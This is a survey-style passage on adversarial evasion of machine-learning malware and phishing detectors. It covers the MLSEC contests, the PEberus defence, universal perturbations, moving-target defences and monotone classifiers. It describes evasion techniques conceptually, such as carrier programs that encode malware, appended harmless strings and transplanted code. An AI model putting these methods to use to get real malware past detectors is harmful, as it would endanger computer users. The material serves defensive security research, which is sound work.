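In 2020 the organisers added a challenge for defenders. Anyone could submit a detector if it raised false alarms on at most 1% of harmless files, caught at least 90% of ordinary malware and returned a verdict within five seconds. Attackers then had about six weeks to get 50 new files past three models. Everyone had a copy of the EMBER model, but the other two were hidden, and attackers could only send them files and receive verdicts. Each working file earned a point for every model it got past, for a maximum total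 of 150. If contestants tied, the one with fewer queries won.

About 60 people registered for the 2020 competition, according to *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) by CUJO AI, the security company that co-organised it. Two submitted a valid defence, five got a working file past at least one model, and the engines processed 5,654 queries in total. The organisers had hoped for more defences but thought themselves lucky to get two, since they were asking for free copies of something that companies sell.

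Ceschin and Botacin reached 150 points on 6 September. In the competition's last hours, Ryan Reeves matched their score with fewer queries, and the organisers declared him the winner. They then read his write-up and discovered that for the last five days their system had accepted every file as working, even those that crashed. Someone had introduced the error while fixing a smaller one. Without the points he gained from this error, Reeves lost the lead, and Ceschin and Botacin took first place with 741 queries, about five for each point. The runners-up had 47 and 44 points.

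Counting evasion without checking whether the files still work, as many published studies do, had been enough to change the winner.

Ceschin and Botacin had also submitted one of the two hidden defences, as the rules allowed, so only one model was unknown to them. CUJO AI later advised future attackers to enter the defenders' challenge too.

### PEberus and its memory of earlier queries

The unknown model was PEberus, which won the defenders' challenge. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of defence, any of which can get a file flagged.

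PEberus looks for mismatches between the content a model reads and the content a program uses. It flags a file if the gaps between its sections contain anything but zeros, if the data after its end makes up too much of its size, or if two of its sections are identical. Attackers then have to add harmless content somewhere less convenient, and copying the same harmless section many times no longer works.

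The second is a set of six classifiers. Four are decision-tree models trained on EMBER's features without the header fields, which are too easy to change. Three of those four also ignore content that Windows would not load, and some leave out the statistics that added text distorts most. The fifth is a monotone classifier, and the sixth is a collection of signatures for well-known malware.

The third is a memory. Whenever PEberus flags a file, it stores a summary of it. If the classifiers later pass a file $x$, PEberus compares it with the stored set $H$ and flags it anyway if

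$$\min_{h \in H} \lVert \psi(x) - \psi(h) \rVert_1 < \tau$$

Here $\psi$ gives two of EMBER's feature groups, the byte counts and the joint counts of byte values and randomness, and $\tau$ is a fixed limit. The formula adds up the differences between two files' features to get a distance, then tests whether the distance to the closest stored file is less than $\tau$.

This defense targets the automated searches used in previous years, which send many slightly different versions of one file. The system stores the first rejected version in its memory, and later versions that resemble it fail even if they would have fooled every classifier. An attacker who receives only verdicts cannot tell which part of the system rejected the file, so the search also gets misleading verdicts.

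Quiring and colleagues considered storing every file, including those rated harmless, which would reveal a search sooner. They decided against it because the organisers might submit the same harmless files repeatedly to check for false alarms, and PEberus would have flagged the repeats. The 1% limit on false alarms constrains the whole design. PEberus has ten components, counting the three mismatch checks, the six classifiers and the memory. If each wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of harmless files, together they would reach the limit.

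PEberus had an evasion rate of 23%, compared with 58% for the defence by Ceschin and Botacin and 94% for the EMBER model. Unusually, the contest calculated these rates using only working files that got past at least one of the three models. Because this leaves out attempts that failed against all three, the percentages rank the defences but don't measure an attacker's chance of success.

Adding harmless content to malware got no files past PEberus. One contestant tried this with a genetic search. Ceschin and Botacin began by adding harmless strings and random bytes, which got 36 files past EMBER and eight past their own model, but none past PEberus. Another contestant got 18% of the files past PEberus by signing them with home-made digital certificates. Only Ceschin and Botacin eventually got all 50 files past PEberus.

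The contest provided little evidence of how well the memory works, because Quiring and colleagues do not report how many files it caught on its own. The winners had tested their files against their own models first and sent few queries, so the memory had few to store. A vendor would also struggle to use this defence for software that runs on customers' computers, because the vendor never receives the queries that attackers send to their own copies.

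### Why hiding the program beat searching for changes

Ceschin and Botacin got past PEberus with an improved carrier. Their 2019 version evaded only the EMBER model, because their own detector recognised functions that carriers typically import. They gave the new carrier the same imports as an ordinary program that their detector classified as harmless, but PEberus still caught most of the files. They guessed that it was detecting parts of the hidden malware, the only thing that differed between files, so they encoded the malware to hide those parts.

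The monotone classifier in PEberus did not help because a carrier with encoded contents removes the signs of malware from a static detector's input. An additive attack leaves those signs in place and has to outweigh them.

The method also needs little information about the target. It exploits a blind spot shared by all detectors that never run the file or unpack its contents, so the attacker doesn't have to search for changes that lower a particular model's score. Quiring and colleagues thought most attackers in 2020 relied on expert knowledge of Windows and ignored how the models had learned. They expected systematic searches to become more common as defences improved.

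Hiding a program does not always work, though. Ceschin and Botacin ran malware through UPX, a free and widely used packer, and all three 2019 models then detected more of it. EMBER's detection rate rose from 67% to 88%. The models had learned to associate UPX with malware regardless of what was inside, but a newly written carrier did not resemble anything they had learned to associate with malware.

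Using one carrier for every file also has a drawback. Ceschin and Botacin found that their altered files had become similar because they shared headers, instructions and imports, so a similarity search could recognise them as a group. PEberus could have used its memory to do the same if it had correctly flagged even one of them and the limit $\tau$ had been wide enough.

Running the files would expose the malware, since the contest required modified malware to behave as it did originally. Quiring and colleagues recommend adding this test, but they left it out because of the five-second limit.

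### Six defences in 2021

More than 120 people registered in 2021, and six defences qualified. For the first time, nobody got a perfect score against the malware detectors. Ceschin and Botacin won both the attack and defence challenges. Their attack scored 196 of 300 possible points with only 600 queries. A new rule forbade carriers from writing the hidden program to disk, so they unpacked it in memory. Ceschin and Botacin's defence no longer used several features based on text strings. Attackers got past it 162 times, the fewest of any model, compared with 1,840 times for the weakest.

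CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that attackers evaded the best models less than 0.2% of the time in almost 90,000 submissions. That figure makes the defences look stronger than they were, because most of the submissions came from one contestant and nearly all of those failed. This contestant sent 55,701 of the 86,860 queries made by the ten contestants on the leaderboard, and scored 114 points. The winners' score of 65% is a better measure of how the six models held up against skilled attackers, although the winners again had inside knowledge of one of the models.

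The organisers also offered a bonus prize for a competitive attack automated with Counterfit, a tool for testing AI systems. The top places still went to contestants who worked out their changes by hand.

### Phishing pages, 2021 and 2022

The 2021 contest had a second track for people who had no experience with Windows programs. Contestants had to change the code of ten artificial phishing pages so that a machine-learning filter gave each one a phishing probability below 0.1, while the page still looked exactly the same in a browser.

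In CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), the organisers explain that they expected a trick to work on all ten pages or on none, so they built seven models of increasing difficulty by limiting how far each of a growing number of features could move the score. This expectation was correct, and four of the nine contestants got all ten pages past all seven models. A team from the antivirus company Kaspersky won with 320 queries, where a perfect entry needed at least 70, while another contestant sent 110,222 queries and scored three points.

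Kaspersky's team encoded each page, mixed in Bible verses so that its characters looked more like ordinary writing, and had the page rebuild itself in the browser. Reeves, who also got a full score, went through a list of popular websites until he found a home page that all seven models accepted, then hid each phishing page inside it.

Reeves's template comes close to a universal bypass, since the same harmless page worked for ten malicious ones. It also worked on seven models, but that is weaker evidence of transfer because the models used the same features and differed mainly in the limits on those features.

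In 2022 the organisers countered the encoding trick by using a browser engine to build each page and training some of the models on the result. This removed the mismatch the trick had exploited. The previous year's attempts stopped working, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022). A contestant's notes, *evasion phishing ai*, put the number of models at eight and describe the solution as simple, though it took several tests to find. Biagio Montaruli won the track. CUJO AI counted 78,214 queries in the track and noted that he had not sent the most.

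In 2022 the organisers dropped both malware challenges, saying they might return, and added a track on face recognition. Contestants altered photographs of ten celebrities so that a model would mistake each one for each of the other nine. Adversa AI, which ran the track, reports in *MLSec 2022* (2022) that the winner scored 89.9999 out of 90. He began by pasting part of one face onto another, and later spent hours on an optimisation method that raised his total by 0.0005%.

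### Contests without live attackers

Other contests had no exchange between attacker and defender, which makes results easier to compare. *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (2018) describes one of these, the AICS'2019 challenge, in which the organisers altered the malware themselves and kept their methods secret. Contestants had to sort Windows malware into five types from records of its behaviour, so a successful attack only made one type look like another.

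The Robust Malware Detection Challenge of 2019 had nine teams. Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* that attackers submitted altered malware and defenders submitted neural networks, each without knowing what the other side had prepared. Each file was represented by which of 22,761 possible functions it imported. Attackers could only add imports, and they did not have to produce a working program.

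All four attacks had evasion rates of 85% to 100% against an undefended network. Two of them, which had reached 94% and 100%, failed on every file against every defended network. Verwer and colleagues conclude that an attacker who doesn't know the target should practise on a defended model, because a file that fools an undefended model may look bizarre to any other.

The scoring was flawed because it ranked each attack by its lowest evasion rate across all the networks. Unaltered malware would have won with 5.4%, since every network missed some of it, while the winning attack scored 2.0%. Additions to the files often made them easier to catch, especially for networks without negative weights.

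In April 2025, ELSA, a European research network on safe AI, held a contest on Android malware detection in connection with a security conference. Researchers from the University of Cagliari organised it. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, describes three tracks, which tested detectors against changes to the feature vectors, changes to real apps, and the natural drift of malware over time. Contestants trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. For the first two tracks, the organisers tested the detectors on 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022 and required a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

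In the first track, the attacker knew the 1.46 million features, saw the detector's scores and could send unlimited queries, but did not know the model. The table gives the share of malware detected after the attacker changed up to 25, 50 or 100 features.

| Detector | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust (winner) | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
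| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

Pierazzi and colleagues had evaded both Drebin, a well-known Android classifier, and Sec-SVM, its hardened version. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the winning system as a sequence of neural networks trained in different ways. The first network gives the verdict if it is confident that an app is malicious, and otherwise passes the app on. Only one network produces the final score, so an attacker who has lowered the first network's score then faces a different network. An attacker who knew about the sequence might plan for this switch, but the contest did not test that.

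DeepTrust detected more than three times as much altered malware as the runner-up, but with 100 changes the attack still got about 75% of previously detected apps past it. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also ran DeepTrust outside the official ranking on the second track, where the attacker modified real apps without knowing the model or its features. Its detection rate fell only from 78.3% to 77.7%. The same attack cut Sec-SVM's rate to 11.7%, so the attack itself was effective. Plain Drebin, which had failed completely against deliberate changes, came first in the third track, which tested how well detectors kept up with ordinary changes in malware. It finished narrowly ahead of DeepTrust.

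### From contest models to products

CUJO AI uploaded ten of the original 2020 files to VirusTotal, together with the winners' altered versions. On average, 79% of the engines detected the originals and 62% detected the altered files. CUJO AI also tested two other changes to the originals, a comparison that many such tests lack. Adding sections of meaningless data lowered the average to 65%, only three points above the winners' result, and putting the files into ordinary self-extracting archives lowered it to 53%. Some engines flagged an altered file after missing the original.

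Ceschin and Botacin checked how five products that use machine learning, including Cylance, classified two of their altered files. All five had detected both originals, but seven of the ten verdicts changed to harmless after the alterations. Cylance missed one altered file and caught the other. Two files are far too few to compare products, but the result suggests that the carrier also worked against models outside the contest.

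The contest models lacked the other layers of protection that a product can have. However, the contest allowed them false alarms on 1% of harmless files, which made them harder to evade than they would have been under a stricter limit. Vendors want at most 0.1%, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

A successful attack in a contest is also better evidence of a weakness than a failed one is of robustness. Ceschin and Botacin proved that PEberus's static design had a gap by getting 50 working files past it. Its resistance to the other contestants is weaker evidence, because there were only a few of them and the top prize was $2,500 in cloud credits. By comparison, *REPLICANT* (2026) reports 379,680 tests of attacks that modify real Android apps.

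None of the contests measured universal bypasses directly. The organisers scored each file separately, so a contestant who reused one carrier for all 50 files got the same score as someone who found 50 different changes.

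## One change for many files, 2020 to 2026

Since 2016, researchers in image recognition had been measuring how well a single change works on many inputs, which the contest organisers did not do. Malware researchers later adopted their definition and their term, "universal perturbation".

### One direction for many images

An ordinary attack on an image classifier calculates a separate small change for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one change $v$ that works on most pictures:

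$$\lVert v \rVert \le \xi, \qquad \Pr_x\big[k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $k(x)$ is the label the network gives picture $x$, $\xi$ is the largest change allowed, and $\delta$ is the share of pictures that may keep their label. They built $v$ by going through 10,000 pictures. Whenever the current $v$ failed to change a picture's label, they added the smallest extra change that would do so, then trimmed $v$ back to the size limit. The finished $v$ moved no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and it changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new pictures, depending on the network.

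To change a picture's label, an attacker has to move the picture across the decision boundary, which separates inputs with different labels. If a classifier simply adds up weights, the boundary is flat and the shortest way across it is in the same direction for every input. That is why the forty strings in the worked example lowered every file's score by the same amount. A deep network's boundary is curved, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the shortest way across for many pictures and found that most of these directions lay close to a small shared set. A random change of a given size fooled a network on 10% of pictures. Restricting the random change to 100 of the shared directions raised this to nearly 38%, and the change they had built to reuse across pictures reached 85%.

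### A short sequence of edits

Labaca-Castro, Muñoz-González and colleagues brought the idea to malware in 2021. The image definition does not carry over directly, because the same edit changes the features of different programs by different amounts. Appending a 100 KB block to a 50 KB program makes the block two-thirds of the new file, so it dominates any feature that measures proportions. In a 5 MB program the same block is about 2% of the file. In the notation of Pierazzi and colleagues, a fixed edit $\mathbf{T}$ gives a feature change

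$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) - \varphi(z)$$

that depends on the program $z$.

Labaca-Castro and colleagues therefore searched over edits to working files. For Windows, as Ling and colleagues describe it, they listed possible edits, such as adding or renaming a section or packing and unpacking the program, and used a greedy search to find a short sequence that works on nearly any malicious file. A greedy search adds one edit at a time, keeping whichever helps most. With ten possible edits and a sequence of three, it tries 30 candidates on the sample files instead of all 1,000 sequences, but it can miss edits that help only in combination. The agent that Anderson and colleagues trained had a much larger search problem, because it had to choose a new sequence for every file.

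Ling and colleagues call the probability of evasion high but give no figure for it. Some of the listed edits, especially packing, do more than add content to a file, so the sequences do not test only whether harmless additions can outweigh signs of malware.

As a defence, Labaca-Castro and colleagues proposed finding the sequences of changes that work on many files and training the detector on malware altered in those ways. In their Android experiments, this limited an attacker with white-box access to an evasion rate of about 20%. The detection rate on ordinary malware fell by about three percentage points at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the loss may well differ at the stricter thresholds that vendors want.

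They argue that this works better than training on altered feature vectors, because the range of possible vectors is too large to cover easily, while a sequence of edits that fools the model on most files points to a specific weakness. Once the defender has repaired that weakness, the attacker has to search for a new one. Muñoz-González and Labaca-Castro, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, a short account of the work, accept that the detector will not resist every possible edit and suggest repeating the process as people find new edits that fool it. Lowd and Meek recommended essentially the same retraining for spam filters, except that here the defender searches for the edits before the attacker does. How well this works depends on how many other universal changes are left to find.

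### A bank of harmless code

Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on Android malware detectors uses the same stock of code from harmless apps for every malicious app, but selects different pieces each time.

The researchers built their stock of code pieces only once. They had white-box access to Drebin, a detector that adds up weights for the features present in an app. They took the 500 features that most strongly indicated a harmless app and looked for five pieces of real code containing each one. Cutting a working piece out of an app brings other features along, so they inserted every piece into a nearly empty app, recorded which features appeared, and discarded any piece whose features together counted towards malware.

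To alter a malicious app, the program ranks the pieces by how far each would lower that app's score. A piece contributes only the features that the app lacks:

$$d_j = r_j \wedge \neg x$$

where $r_j$ lists the features of piece $j$ and $x$ those of the app. Suppose a piece has three features with weights of −0.4, −0.3 and +0.1. It lowers the score of an app with none of them by 0.6, but an app that already has the first feature gets a reduction of only 0.2. The program adds pieces in order of benefit until the app passes. It skips any that would add more than one new permission or a permission that Android classes as dangerous, because an early version had piled up permissions in a way that looked suspicious. The inserted code never runs.

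Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Drebin detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps. Sec-SVM, the hardened version that limits the size of each weight, detected 4,108, or 69% against Drebin's 90%, so the hardening was expensive even without an attack. (Pierazzi and colleagues put part of the loss down to their own implementation.)

Every app that the attack managed to build evaded both detectors, but the tool that edits the code failed on some apps. The tool succeeded on 89.5% of apps for Drebin and 80.4% for Sec-SVM, which are the evasion rates if a failed build counts as a failed attack. When the researchers kept adding pieces until an app scored as low as ordinary harmless apps do, the figures were 85% and 73.3%. They attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype, which is plausible, since the failures came from crashes and not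 from the detectors. They checked that the altered apps still worked only by installing and starting them on an emulated phone.

Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, as its designers intended, but the resulting apps were not much larger or more complicated than those that evaded Drebin. A single transplanted piece of code can carry many features, so counting changed features overstates how much harder the defence makes the attack.

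Pierazzi and colleagues did not add one fixed selection from the stock to every app, but Drebin's design suggests that this would have worked well. The detector adds up weights, so its boundary is flat, and the strongest pieces lower the score of almost any app that does not already contain their features. An attacker would have to add enough pieces to get the highest-scoring malware through, so most apps would carry more inserted code than they needed.

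Bostani and colleagues later removed the need for white-box access, according to *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*. They also prepare a set of changes by transplanting code from Android apps, but then add randomly chosen changes until the app evades detection. This needs few queries, but the resulting changes are larger and easier to notice.

### Detectors that switch between models

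All of these attacks assume that the target stays the same from one file to the next. A moving-target defence tries to prevent that by keeping several models and changing which of them gives the verdict, or by replacing them from time to time. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four such systems on two collections of Android apps and one of Windows programs:

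- **DeepMTD** makes several altered copies of one network and flags an input when too few of them agree.
- **Morphence** also makes copies, trains some of them on altered malware, uses the most confident one, and replaces the set after a certain number of queries.
- **MTDeep** treats the choice of model as a game between attacker and defender.
- **StratDef** picks a model for each prediction from a deliberately varied set.

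They ran two kinds of tailored attack against these systems and, for comparison, some simpler ones. A transfer attack builds substitute models, alters each malicious file until it fools most of them, and then tries it on the target. A query attack adds features to a file and checks the target's verdict each time. They also measured reuse by searching the transfer attack's output for identical sets of changes in different files.

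| Collection | Reused changes, average evasion | Query attack, average evasion |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 20% | 84.6% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 4.7% | 91% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 3.3% | 79.6% |

Reuse did much worse, although it reached 77% against the weakest system on DREBIN. The gap is weaker evidence about universal changes than it seems, because nobody had searched for a change that would work on many files, and the test measured only accidental repeats. The reused changes also came from substitute models, whereas the query attack received a verdict from the real target after every step. All of the attacks altered lists of features, and Rashid and Such did not build the corresponding programs.

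Rashid and Such's query attack itself relied heavily on reuse, since it worked from the same list of features for every malicious file. They assumed an attacker who has the target's training data, sorts the possible features by how often they occur in harmless files, and goes down the list until the file passes. Apart from features that a file already has or cannot take, the changes to any two files differ only in how far down the list the attacker went. A fixed portion of the list, long enough for most files, would be a universal change in the strict sense and would presumably have done far better than the accidental repeats. They did not report testing this.

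Switching between models can also make a single altered file unreliable. Rashid and Such resubmitted each successful file 100 times. On every system except StratDef, a file that had passed once always passed. On StratDef, files from an attacker without the training data passed 95% of the time on average for DREBIN, 65.4% for AndroZoo and 53% for SLEIPNIR. If an attacker sent one change to many customers, some copies would therefore fail by chance.

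DeepMTD and MTDeep were the easiest to evade with reused changes, and they also rarely changed models. MTDeep's calculations led it to use the same model every time, and DeepMTD replaces its model copies only when it is idle. Rashid and Such recommend using models of different types, so that a weakness in one is less likely to appear in the others.

### Reused and tailored changes compared

Several of the studies in earlier sections tried both approaches on the same target, which allows a rough comparison.

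| Target | One change, many files | A change for each file |
|---|---|---|
| Hidost, PDF files (Xu and colleagues, 2016) | 67% | 100% |
| Byte-level network (Kreuk and colleagues, 2018) | 75% | about 99% |
| Imported functions (Dautartas and colleagues, 2026) | about 43% | about 94% |

Tailored changes did better than shared ones every time, as expected, since an attacker who can tailor a change to each file can always use the shared one instead. The size of the gap seems to depend on how hard people searched for a reusable change. Dautartas and colleagues' import lists, chosen by popularity, did worse than the best sequence Xu and colleagues tested, and the accidental repeats in the moving-target test did worst. Skylight's strings, which came from studying the model, got about 84% of files past Cylance, so a tailored attack could have improved on them by at most about 16 points.

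A universal change also has to be large, because it must work on the hardest file that the attacker wants to get through, while a tailored attack can stop as soon as its one file passes. In images, the universal change that fooled a network on 85% of pictures had a size of 2,000 on the scale that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used, about 4% of the size of an average picture. From their figures, and an input of roughly 150,000 numbers, the smallest change for a single picture comes to about 50, a fortieth as much. The extra size is usually not a problem for malware authors, unless the detector checks how much of a file is unused, as PEberus does.

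An attacker with a reusable change has to search only once. In the moving-target test, fewer than 80 queries per file were enough to get past most of the systems on DREBIN, but repeating the search for 10,000 files could take up to 800,000 queries. A system like Morphence, which replaced its models after about 1,000 queries in this test, would replace them every dozen files or so. With a reusable change, the attacker sends the target nothing until the real attack, so PEberus has no failed earlier versions of the file to store in the memory it relies on. The saving is smaller when attackers have a private copy of the detector, because their queries then take only computing time. Xu and colleagues, for example, needed about 17 minutes per file against PDFrate.

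An attacker can also try the shared change first and tailor changes only for the files on which it fails, as Xu and colleagues did with their stored sequences.

### When the change becomes a signature

A fixed change adds the same block to every file, so a defender who recognises the block in one file can write an ordinary signature that detects all the others, including malware that nobody has seen before. The main advantage of new malware over a signature scanner is that each file looks different, and a universal bypass removes that advantage.

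How well a signature for the added content works depends on where that content came from. Bytes that an attacker calculated from a network's gradient appear in no harmless program, so a signature for them should cause almost no false alarms. Skylight's strings, however, came from a popular game, so a vendor who flagged every file containing them would also flag the game on customers' computers. That kind of mistake probably led Cylance to create its exception list. The vendor would need a narrower rule, such as one that flags the game's text only in files without the game's other properties, and the attacker could then look for ways around that rule.

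Tailored changes can also leave a common pattern, as the shared carrier program did in Ceschin and Botacin's contest files. Pierazzi and colleagues tried to avoid this by putting code in randomly chosen places and generating new versions of the one artificial part that their method needs. They also argue against obfuscating every malicious program the same way, because antivirus companies often flag files just for being obfuscated or packed. They did not test how quickly a defender would have found a pattern without these precautions.

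A signature blocks one universal change but does not fix the model's weakness. For a single image network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found five universal changes by going through the pictures in different orders, and no two were much alike. They also tried to remove the weakness by training one network against ten universal changes. A new search then found another change that fooled the network on 76.2% of pictures, compared with 93.7% before the training. After a second round of training the figure was 80.0%, and further rounds did not improve on the first.

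The 20% that Labaca-Castro and colleagues reached with Android malware is a much better result for the defender, possibly because an image attacker can change every pixel in any direction, while a malware author has a limited list of edits that keep a program working. The many other games whose strings worked against Cylance suggest that malware authors still have plenty of content to put into those edits.

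## Detectors whose score cannot be lowered by additions, 2018 to 2026

A vendor who discovers a universal bypass can write a signature for it or retrain the model, but the attacker can then look for another. A monotone classifier prevents any bypass that only increases a file's feature values, because such increases can never lower its malware score.

In the worked example, every file starts with a score of −1.0. Adding forty harmless strings, each with a weight of −0.1, lowered a malicious file's score from 3.5 to −0.5, below the detection threshold of 0. If the designer sets every negative weight to zero, the strings have no effect and the score stays at 3.5.

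Removing the negative weights can also make the detector flag harmless programs. For example, a harmless program with one suspicious feature, weighted +1.5, and ten of the harmless strings scored −1.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 on the original detector, which let it through. Without the negative weights it scores +0.5, so the detector wrongly flags it.

The designer could fix this false alarm by starting every file at −2.0. The harmless program then scores −0.5 again, and the malicious file still scores 2.5. But a malicious file whose only suspicious feature is the one worth +1.5 now scores −0.5 and passes, although the original detector would have caught it.

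### Why additions cannot help

Let $x$ be a file's features before an attack and $x'$ its features afterwards. If the attacker has only added things, $x'_i \ge x_i$ for every feature $i$. For a detector that adds up weights, the change in score is

$$s(x') - s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,(x'_i - x_i) \ge 0$$

Each term is a non-negative weight times a non-negative change, so the sum cannot be negative, and a file above the threshold stays above it.

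This argument holds no matter how much the attacker adds, which file the additions go into, or whether the attacker can see the model's weights. No additive attack can work, so no additive universal bypass can exist, and the vendor doesn't need to know which strings attackers are using.

The same reasoning extends to a neural network if every layer has non-negative weights and the function applied after each layer never decreases, because raising an input then never lowers any layer's output. For decision trees, the training software limits the values each branch may produce so that the branch for a higher feature value never gives a lower result.

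Making only the last layer's weights non-negative doesn't stop additions from lowering an ordinary network's score. Suppose a hidden unit computes $\max(0, 2a - b)$, where $a$ is a suspicious feature and $b$ a harmless string, and the last layer gives this unit a weight of +1. A file with the suspicious feature scores 2, and adding the string lowers the score to 1. *Mal2GCN* (2021) describes a detector built from two neural networks and reports that it resisted added code only when both had non-negative weights.

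A monotone detector also makes some unavoidable errors. If a harmless program has every feature of a malicious one, plus others, it must score at least as high, so the detector cannot flag the malicious program without also flagging the harmless one. An ordinary detector can use the extra features to tell the two apart, but an attacker can add those features to the malicious program.

### Non-negative networks

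In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues applied the idea to MalConv, to a simpler malware detector and to spam filters. After each training step, they reset any negative weight to zero. They then gave the attacker full access to each model.

The simpler malware detector adds up weights for about 67,000 six-byte sequences that a file may contain. The attacker added the sequences with the most negative weights, one at a time and in the same order for every file. Every file had passed by the 41st sequence, so the universal bypass was at most 246 bytes long. The spam filters were even weaker. One list of seven words got every message past the first, and one list of four words got every message past the second. All three models have flat decision boundaries, which is why a single list could work on every file or message.

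| Detector | Attacked inputs that passed | Accuracy without attack | Malware or spam caught without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 95.4% | 94.1% | 97.2% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 0.6% | 89.4% | 88.8% |
| Byte sequences | 100% | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative | 0% | 91.1% | 88.5% |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 100% | 96.5% | 99.3% |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails, non-negative | 0% | 82.6% | 82.0% |
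| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails, non-negative | 0% | 93.6% | 94.0% |

For malware, most of the lost accuracy came from missed malicious files. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because vendors already prefer missing some malware to raising false alarms. But their figures imply that all four malware detectors flagged about 7% to 10% of harmless files. Vendors want at most 0.1%, and the table does not show how much accuracy non-negative weights lose at that level.

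Added content got 0.6% of files past the non-negative MalConv, which its design should have prevented. The network had learned to treat the symbol it uses to pad short files as a slight sign of malware, probably because the malicious training files were shorter on average. Content added to the end of a file replaces some of this padding, so it could lower the score. This mattered only for small files in which the new section made up half of the resulting file, and random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the network to represent the padding symbol as zeros.

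The flaw may also explain why large numbers of harmless strings fooled a version of MalConv without negative weights in the 2019 evasion contest. According to *Mal2GCN*, other studies also got past the non-negative MalConv by appending content. These attacks do not invalidate the proof, because they violate its assumption that the attacker can only increase the network's inputs.

*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) reports that a network with non-negative weights missed 6.29% of malware and flagged 0.75% of harmless files. It also proposes penalising negative weights during training instead of forbidding them. The network can then learn some very useful signs of harmlessness, but an attacker can exploit any remaining negative weights to lower the score by adding content.

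The approach depends on attackers wanting only to make malware look harmless. Fleshman and colleagues also tried it on image recognition, where an attacker can change any pixel and may want to turn any label into any other. It gave some protection against weaker attacks, but they acknowledge that stronger ones defeat it.

### Choosing features that can only rise

Non-negative weights help only if attackers cannot lower the features themselves. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, went through the features of an existing detector and asked of each one whether an attacker could cheaply switch it on, switch it off or do both. They dropped features that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the addresses a program contacts and most of its header data. Of 13 categories, they kept eight, some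 of them only after redesign:

- **Digital signatures.** Anyone can remove a signature, but getting one from a trusted company is hard. The feature therefore records that a trusted company has *not* signed the file, which an attacker can only make true.
- **Packers.** An attacker can easily swap one packer for another, so a single feature records whether the file uses any packer at all.
- **Counts.** A count of file operations becomes a series of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files.
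- **Imports.** A program can load a library at the start or while running. Since switching between the two is easy, one feature covers both.

Some of these features come from running the program in a sandbox, so this is not a purely static detector.

Incer and colleagues used 1.1 million files that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. At each of five dates, they trained on earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. Ordinary decision trees with all the features caught 74.6% of malware on average, with false alarms on 0.9% of harmless files. Monotone trees with the reduced feature set caught 61.9%, with false alarms on 1.0%. The researchers call the difference of about 13 percentage points "the cost of security". The difference ranged from 8 points at one date to almost 20 at another.

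The monotone trees had only about half as many features and also had to obey the constraint, and the study doesn't show how much each change contributed to those 13 points. They also relied heavily on whether a file was packed and on a reputation score from the security company Symantec, based on how many customers had run the file before. A detector without access to a large customer base might lose more.

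Incer and colleagues then combined the two detectors, flagging a file if either one flagged it. The combination caught 73% of malware with about 1% false alarms, nearly as much malware as the ordinary detector caught alone. The monotone detector caught 56% of all malware, and no change on the researchers' list of easy modifications can hide those files. An attacker limited to such changes could therefore hide at most the other 17% of malware, or about 23% of the files the combination caught. However, the monotone detector has to use a stricter threshold than it would alone, because the two detectors share one allowance of false alarms.

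### Microsoft's monotone models

Microsoft says this research inspired the monotone models in its Defender antivirus. It deployed the first ones in late 2018, more than half a year before Skylight published the Cylance bypass, and had three in use by July 2019. The models use logistic regression, which adds up weights. They run on Microsoft's servers, so an attacker cannot test files privately against a copy of the model, as Ashkenazy and Zini did with Cylance's.

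As expected, Microsoft found that the monotone models caught less malware overall than its ordinary ones. Microsoft runs them alongside the ordinary models to catch malware that would otherwise get through because of its harmless features. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotone model blocked malware that no other model caught. Microsoft does not say what share of all detections this was, or how many false alarms the model raised.

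The main example in Microsoft's post is LockerGoga, ransomware that carried a digital signature from a trusted authority. Microsoft says attackers often get such signatures by impersonating real businesses. Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures. Incer and colleagues instead trusted a short list of companies that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data. A newly impersonated business would not be on that list, but malware signed with credentials stolen from a listed company would still be trusted.

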